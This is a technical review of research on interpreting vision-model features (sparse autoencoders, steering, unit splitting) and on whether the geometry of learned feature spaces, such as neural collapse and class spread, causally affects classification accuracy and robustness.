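Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that a feature's strongest response can occur far from its cause. They studied CLIP's vision transformer, in which attention passes information between all parts of the image. One feature, which they named "despair", responded most strongly at a patch of floor. The response depended on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture and occurred only when the picture also contained a frowning face.

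To find what causes a feature to activate, one method traces the activation back through the network and scores each image patch by its contribution. In a test of these scores, adding patches to a blank image in order of score restored the feature's activation faster than adding the patches where the feature was most active. This intervention on the image links image regions to features, but it doesn't test whether the features affect a prediction.

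Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that activated on patches away from the image content that caused the activation were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% of those inspected at layer 22. In late transformer layers, someone who names a feature by looking at the patch where it activates most strongly can therefore get the name wrong.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on the features instead. It uses vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model. The researchers gave the encoder a blank white image, added one feature's direction to the activations at every position, and prompted the language model to describe the image. The description becomes the feature's name, and the method needs no image dataset beyond the one used to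 train the autoencoder.

A description of a feature can be checked by having an image generator draw it and measuring how often the feature responds more to the drawing than to a random photograph. In the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, this happened 67.5% of the time for descriptions made by steering, and 79.1% for descriptions made from the images that activated the feature most, with a heat map marking the active regions. Combining the two methods gave 83.8%. Steering alone was the weaker method by this measure, though larger language models gave better descriptions.

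Steering did help with features that respond to backgrounds. For one such feature, steering produced a description of thin branches with berries, while the top images led to "bird perched on a branch". Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features whose overlap scores differed most between the two methods. For 41.7% of these features in the InternVL3 model, top images with heat maps led to a description of an animal while steering indicated a background. This figure fell to 6.3% when the researchers hid the parts of the top images where the feature was inactive, so masking also removes most of this problem. The 300 features are not a typical sample, because the researchers selected them for disagreement between the methods.

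### Does suppressing a feature change the class?

Sharma tested the link between features and predictions with eight hand-picked aircraft features and the 50 test patches that most activated each one. In one set of tests, Sharma blurred the image where the feature was strongest. In the other, Sharma zeroed the feature in the autoencoder, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the classifier on them.

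| Change | Average fall in the true class's logit | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the indicated cell | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random cell | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 cells around the indicated one | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 × 3 cells around a random one | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
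| Suppress a random feature at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |

The regions that the features pointed to clearly mattered for the prediction. The share of predictions that changed ranged from 4% for a landing gear feature to 54% for one that responded mainly to flap fairings on the wings. These regions had a larger effect than random regions, but part of the difference may arise because a random region is more likely to contain sky.

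Suppressing the features lowered the logit only slightly and never changed the class. This is compatible with the blurring result, because blurring nine of the 49 cells damages every feature in that area, whereas suppression removes only one of 8,192 features. Suppressing a feature at a single position has even less effect, because the network then averages over all 49 positions. Sharma concludes that the evidence for a class is spread over many features and positions. The study didn't test this by suppressing related features together, and it covers only one network and one autoencoder.

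Replacing larger parts of a network can have a much larger effect. Cirillo and colleagues gave a recording of rain to a vision transformer that recognises sounds from pictures of their frequencies, but replaced the output of one module in the first block with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The module's output can therefore determine the predicted class, but the module is too large for this result to show which features inside it were responsible.

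### Splitting a unit without changing the network

Replacing a network's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction can lower accuracy, because the reconstruction is never perfect. DUNE, a method by Bağcı and colleagues, avoids this by dividing a polysemantic unit's incoming weights among several new units whose activations add up to that of the original unit.

The method collects the inputs that most activate the unit and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to its value. For example, a unit might have incoming weights (2, 3, 1) and no constant. A dog image produces activations of (4, 0, 2) in the previous layer, so the contributions are (8, 0, 2) and the unit's value before any activation function is 10. An ocean image produces activations of (0, 3, 2), with contributions (0, 9, 2) and a value of 11. The two contribution vectors point in different directions,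 and a clustering algorithm separates them without being given the number of concepts.

DUNE then assigns the first weight to a dog unit and the second to an ocean unit. Since the third contributes about equally to both, each unit gets half of it. The dog unit has weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the ocean unit has weights (0, 3, 0.5). On the dog image, the dog unit outputs 9 and the ocean unit outputs 1. On the ocean image, they output 1 and 10. The two outputs always add up to the original value.

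Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer. Coherence measures the similarity among the images that most activate a unit, and higher is better. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet images classified correctly from the rebuilt features.

| Representation | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 77.6% |
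| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 84.3% |

DUNE's accuracy is guaranteed because any division of the weights would give the same sum, so it is not evidence that the division is meaningful. The coherence score is evidence, but it again relies on top images. DUNE also ranked first, though only narrowly, on a broader measure of how well a one-concept description predicts a unit's activation on all images.

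Intervening on units gives more direct evidence of what they stand for. In a model that writes captions for photographs, Bağcı and colleagues found the DUNE units that contributed most to recognising an object, such as a cake, and made their values negative. The captions then omitted the cake but kept more of the other content than they did after similar changes to the original units or to autoencoder features. This links the units to the model's captions, but the study didn't test whether changing individual DUNE units alters the class that an image classifier predicts.

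## Does changing the geometry change the accuracy?

DUNE splits units without changing any output of the network. One can also change the distances, angles and magnitudes throughout a feature space without changing the network's predictions. Distances and angles therefore can't determine accuracy by themselves. If geometry affects accuracy, it must do so through something else, such as how a network trains or how another classifier later uses its features.

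### Different distances, same logits

Take any matrix $A$ that has an inverse. Replace every feature vector $h$ by $Ah$, and the head's weights $W$ by $WA^{-1}$. The logits are then

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) + b = Wh + b .$$

They are the same as before for every possible input, so accuracy is unchanged on training images, new images and adversarial examples alike.

In the simplest case, $A$ multiplies one channel by 10 and $A^{-1}$ divides that channel's weights by 10. If we do this to the shine channel of the four-channel example, its weights for cat, dog and car go from (0.5, 0, 1) to (0.05, 0, 0.1).

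| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with a shiny object | (4, 1, 0, 2) | (4, 1, 0, 20) |
| Cat without one | (4, 1, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0, 0) |
| Dog with a shiny object | (1, 4, 0, 2) | (1, 4, 0, 20) |
| Distance between the two cats | 2 | 20 |
| Distance from the first cat to the dog | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Angle between the two cats | 26° | 78° |
| Angle between the first cat and the dog | 55° | 12° |
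| First cat's logits for cat, dog and car | 5, 3, −2 | 5, 3, −2 |

The first cat's nearest neighbour is now the dog instead of the other cat. Both networks still classify all three photographs correctly, although someone who looked only at the features would conclude that the second network confuses cats with dogs. We can't tell whether a shine activation of 20 is stronger evidence than one of 2 without knowing the weights applied to each.

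Other choices of $A$ can make the geometry look better. If no class mean is a weighted sum of the others, some $A$ makes the means equal in length and perpendicular to each other, so the centred means form the simplex of neural collapse. This could give a network with 60% accuracy equally spaced class means without correcting any of its mistakes.

Some properties stay the same under every $A$. A class that has shrunk to a point remains a point, and classes that a flat boundary can separate remain separable.

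Some changes to the geometry preserve accuracy without any change to the weights. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the differences between the 1,000 class weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions of the 2,048-dimensional feature space. A feature vector can therefore move in at least 1,049 dimensions without affecting any margin, as long as its activations stay non-negative.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that if two networks give the same probabilities for every input, and the classes are diverse enough, then their features can differ only by an invertible linear map $A$. This diversity condition requires more classes than feature dimensions, so ResNet-50 on ImageNet doesn't meet it.

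### What limits this freedom in practice

Mixing channels can produce negative activations, which ReLU cannot output, so most choices of $A$ require another layer. One can always scale a channel by a positive number, by multiplying its incoming weights by that number and dividing its outgoing weights by it.

Weight decay penalises extreme scaling, provided it covers both the incoming and the outgoing weights. Suppose the squares of a channel's incoming weights add up to 1, and so do the squares of its outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 changes these sums to 100 and 0.01, so the total rises from 2 to 100.01. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only the head is penalised, training can lower the penalty by shrinking the head's weights and enlarging the features, without changing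 the logits. Normalisation prevents this by fixing the lengths.

A rotation changes every channel but preserves all distances and angles. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that a rotation can spread two independent computations over all the units of a layer while each keeps its own subspace. Someone examining the units one at a time would then miss that the computations are still separate.

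Later training also breaks the equivalence. The gradient for a weight in the head is proportional to the activation it multiplies. After we multiply a channel by 10, a training step changes its head weights by ten times as much, and those weights multiply activations that are ten times larger, so the step changes the logits through that channel 100 times as much. Two networks that agree on every input can therefore disagree after one more step on the same image. New probes trained on the two networks can also disagree if they have few labels or a weight penalty.

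### Same behaviour, different representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) determines exactly how much linear networks with one hidden layer can differ inside while behaving alike. It describes all the weights that fit the training data equally well, and shows that most of these solutions allow almost any pattern of similarities between the hidden vectors of different inputs.

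They then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and adjusted it until the hidden activations of 1,024 training images, plotted together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image. They also tested changes that preserve the network's output exactly, such as rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units whose outputs are not used. As expected, the test error did not rise.

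When Braun and colleagues added random noise to the weights, however, networks with rescaled or unread units lost accuracy sooner than the original. In linear networks, the solutions that best withstand such noise have small activations and small readout weights, and the similarities between inputs are the same in all of them. This may be why separately trained networks often have similar internal representations, since training tends to favour small weights even though the task doesn't require them.

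Ordinary training can also leave lasting differences in features. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) started pairs of small convolutional networks from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same sequence of mixed digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The similarity of their features, on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and overall size, was about 0.86. In a separate run with five pairs, it was 0.81 after 50,000 shared training steps.

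The networks in these pairs disagreed on about 3% of the test images. The similarity score also counts a rescaled channel as a difference, and the networks had no weight decay or normalisation to discourage rescaling. Linear probes suggest that the differences involved little class information. With 500 labelled images per class, probes on the two networks differed by 0.1 points on average. With 50 per class, the gap was 0.6 points, so the differences mattered a little when labels were scarce.

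*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also found that very similar representations nearly always supported similar accuracy, but that similar accuracy often occurred with dissimilar representations.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and others learned the same pictures by gradient descent. The outputs matched, but the units of the bred networks tended to correspond to meaningful parts of the picture, while the trained networks handled related parts separately and mixed unrelated ones. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same flaw and that it harms their ability to generalise and learn. They present this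 as a hypothesis, and networks that each draw one picture are weak evidence about image classifiers.

Two of the same researchers, Lehman and Stanley (2026), later tested whether the way a network computes a function affects how much it forgets, in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. One example is $y = |x|$, which a hand-built network can compute with a single weight controlling the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly trained networks towards a different slope and back, using only positive values of $x$, and then checked their outputs for negative values. The hand-built networks forgot much less than networks that had learned the function from examples. However, when the new slope was too far from the old one, training could break the structure shared by the two sides.

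This is good evidence that internal organisation can affect later learning when the starting function is the same. However, the new patterns suited the hand-built networks, and none of the networks was a classifier. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) builds on the same hypothesis by learning an additional loss that encourages regular internal patterns.

### Training with a fixed or normalised geometry

Changing the geometry during training, unlike changing it afterwards, makes the network learn a different function. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, changed it during training with a single setting. They gave all feature and weight vectors a length of 1 and multiplied the resulting cosines by a scale factor.

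With a factor of 64, every network classified all its training images correctly, but the classes were comparatively loose and poorly separated. With a factor of 0.1, the classes were better arranged, but accuracy was very poor. Accuracy and geometry were both best at intermediate factors. The looseness at 64 is to be expected. If the true class leads its only rival by 0.1 in cosine, its logit leads by 6.4 and the loss is below 0.002, so tightening the class further would barely reduce the loss.

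Koromilas and colleagues compared several ways of imposing a geometry. They treat each class's weight vector as a prototype, a point on a sphere that the images of the class should approach. Their baseline is ordinary cross-entropy. The other methods are:

- ETF+DR, an earlier method, which fixes the prototypes as a simplex before training and pulls each image's features towards the prototype of its class.
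- NormFace, also an earlier method, which learns the prototypes but gives them and the features a length of 1 and removes the constants.
- NTCE, their first new loss, which compares each prototype with all images in the training batch, where NormFace compares each image with all prototypes.
- NONL, their second, which does the same but leaves images of the prototype's own class out of the comparison, so that the loss no longer pushes them away.

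| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | Mean score on eight other tasks | Error on damaged ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1% | 75.4% | 67.0 | 80.1 |
| ETF+DR | 72.1% | 75.4% | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| NormFace | 72.4% | 76.4% | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| NTCE | 72.9% | 76.7% | 68.3 | 77.6 |
| NONL | 73.6% | 76.5% | 70.7 | 77.8 |

The column for other tasks shows how well new classifiers performed using the frozen features. The last column shows errors on images with noise, blur and other damage, relative to an older network's errors, so lower is better.

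Fixing the prototypes changed the geometry a lot. Koromilas and colleagues measured how evenly the CIFAR-100 class means spread over different directions. A perfect simplex would score 99. Cross-entropy scored 57.1, ETF+DR 94.8 and NONL 99.0. Images within a class also varied in far fewer directions with ETF+DR (18.4) than with cross-entropy (96.4). Yet ETF+DR and cross-entropy had the same accuracy on CIFAR-100.

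On other tasks, ETF+DR was much worse than cross-entropy and NONL was better, although both had brought the class means close to a simplex. For recognising car models, accuracy was 9.8% with ETF+DR, 25.9% with cross-entropy and 38.1% with NONL. However, the geometry was measured in CIFAR networks, while the transfer tests evidently used networks trained on larger datasets. Koromilas and colleagues interpret NONL's results as a benefit of collapse, but this is hard to accept as the whole explanation given how poorly ETF+DR did. The losses also differ in what they compare, how strongly they push classes apart and how they treat length, and any of these differences could affect what information the features retain.

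When some classes had 100 times as many training images as others, the ranking depended on the dataset:

| Method | CIFAR-10, unequal classes | CIFAR-100, unequal classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| ETF+DR | 71.3% | 36.2% |
| NormFace | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| NTCE | 77.3% | 39.0% |
| NONL | 76.3% | 40.0% |

With imbalanced classes, a fixed simplex slightly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and slightly reduced it on CIFAR-100, while the two new losses improved it on both. An imposed simplex might be expected to help most in this setting, because imbalance normally distorts the simplex.

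### A penalty on spread, with matched controls

Alqithami (October 2026), in *CÆNL*, uses more careful controls to study active learning, in which the current network helps choose the images that people label next. The networks started with labels for 10% of the images in a 100-class ImageNet subset and had labels for 60% after five rounds. In each round, they requested labels for the images with the most uncertain predictions.

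The training loss included a penalty on the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, in two late layers. The penalty applied only when the ratio was above a target set at the start. A second, weaker penalty discouraged the class means from moving together. Alqithami compared a constant penalty strength, a strength that declined on a preset schedule, and one that responded to the measured ratio. Separate training runs served to choose the constant and the schedule. The final comparison used ten new runs for each treatment and network:

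| Treatment | ResNet-50: spread ratio | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-18: spread ratio | ResNet-18: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0 | 71.7% | 3.2 | 71.3% |
| Declining strength | 2.7 | 73.0% | 2.2 | 72.8% |
| Responsive strength | 1.6 | 73.4% | 1.7 | 73.1% |
| Constant strength | 1.4 | 73.6% | 1.5 | 73.4% |

In both networks, the treatments with tighter classes were also more accurate. The difference in accuracy between the constant and responsive penalties was within the measurement uncertainty, so there is no sign that monitoring the geometry during training helped. At the stage where 20% of the images had labels, however, ResNet-50 was 0.4 percentage points less accurate with the responsive penalty than with no penalty.

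Alqithami doesn't claim that the tighter geometry caused the gain. The network influences which images get labeled, and the penalty changes the network, so the treatments train on different images. An earlier set of six runs avoids this problem because its images were chosen at random. In those runs, a constant penalty lowered the ratio from 4.0 to 2.9 and raised accuracy from 69.3% to 70.1%. The penalty itself therefore probably helped, though it could have done so in some way other than by tightening the classes.

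### When tight classes guarantee few errors

Alqithami also proves a condition under which tight classes do limit errors. Let $W_{\text{pop}}$ be the average squared distance of an image's features from its class mean, over all images the classifier might receive, and let $d_{\min}$ be the distance between the two closest class means. If all classes are equally common, the nearest-mean rule has an error rate of at most

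$$\frac{4\,W_{\text{pop}}}{d_{\min}^2} .$$

An image less than half of $d_{\min}$ from its own class mean can't be closer to any other mean, so every misclassified image must be at least that far from its own. If the average squared distance, $W_{\text{pop}}$, is small, only a few images can be that far away. When $W_{\text{pop}}$ is 1 and $d_{\min}$ is 5, the error rate is at most 16%. With the same $W_{\text{pop}}$ and a $d_{\min}$ of 2, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

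The limit depends on the closest pair of classes. Two classes could share the same mean while the other 98 lie far apart, and the average separation would still be high. The limit applies to new images only if $W_{\text{pop}}$ includes them. It also concerns the nearest-mean rule, which depends on distances. In the example with the rescaled shine channel, the linear head's predictions can't change, but those of a nearest-mean rule can.

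### Identical features, almost no robustness

Even perfect geometry on unaltered images doesn't indicate how a network will classify slightly altered ones. The networks in the six-run experiments classified about 69% to 73% of unaltered images correctly, but under AutoAttack each got at most one of 5,000 right. None had adversarial training, so this failure is unsurprising. Alqithami constructs an example showing that the features of unaltered images can't rule out such a failure.

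The example has four inputs, each a point in a unit square. The two points of the first class lie a quarter of the way across, one above the other, and those of the second class lie three quarters of the way across. The network turns each point into two features. The first feature determines the predicted class and depends only on horizontal position. It falls steadily from left to right, from 0.98 at the first class to −0.98 at the second, and the predicted class changes where it crosses zero, halfway across. The second feature depends only on height and only adds spread within each class.

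We can now add a narrow dip to the first feature, starting immediately to the right of the first class. The dip has no effect at the two points themselves. It is deepest 0.01 to the right of the first class, where the first feature drops from 0.98 to about −1.02 and the network predicts the second class. A matching bump next to the second class has the opposite effect there.

The dip and bump reduce the distance each point must move to change class from 0.25 to 0.01, and they can be as narrow as one likes. The features, logits and loss of the four original points stay the same, as do the spread within and between classes and the accuracy of 100%. Measurements on the original points therefore cannot distinguish a robust network in this family from a fragile one.

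A narrower dip needs steeper sides, which suggests also measuring how quickly the margin changes with the input. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, and it is larger than $L$ times the size of the attack, the attack can't change the prediction. Tightening the classes doesn't limit $L$. The construction proves that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that trained networks fail for this reason. A dip can also lower ordinary accuracy, because a new image that fell into it would be misclassified.

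### What an intervention would have to hold fixed

To show that geometry itself raises accuracy, an experiment would have to change the geometry without changing anything else that affects learning. The networks would need the same starting weights and the same labelled images in the same order. They would also need equally careful tuning, since Alqithami's responsive penalty looked clearly better than a constant one until the constant penalty was tuned as well.

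The penalty is harder to control for, because any additional loss term changes the gradients, the size of the weights and the network's confidence, so it may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shape of the classes. A fair control would be another penalty of similar strength that leaves the classes as spread out as before. Both sets of features should then get a newly fitted head of the same kind, because otherwise a better head could be mistaken for better features. Methods that rescale channels, such as CAS and CIFS, have a similar problem, since they add a module and change how the rest of the network trains.

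The measurements also need to use a fixed scale or properties that no $A$ can change. Otherwise, a difference between two networks may only reflect a rescaled channel. The measurements must also include new images and, for robustness, inputs close to each image.

Finally, the experiment should produce the same geometry in more than one way. If tight, evenly spaced classes cause higher accuracy, accuracy should rise whether they come from a penalty, a normalised loss or a fixed set of prototypes. On CIFAR-100, NONL and ETF+DR both produced much tighter and more evenly spaced classes than cross-entropy, but only NONL had higher accuracy.
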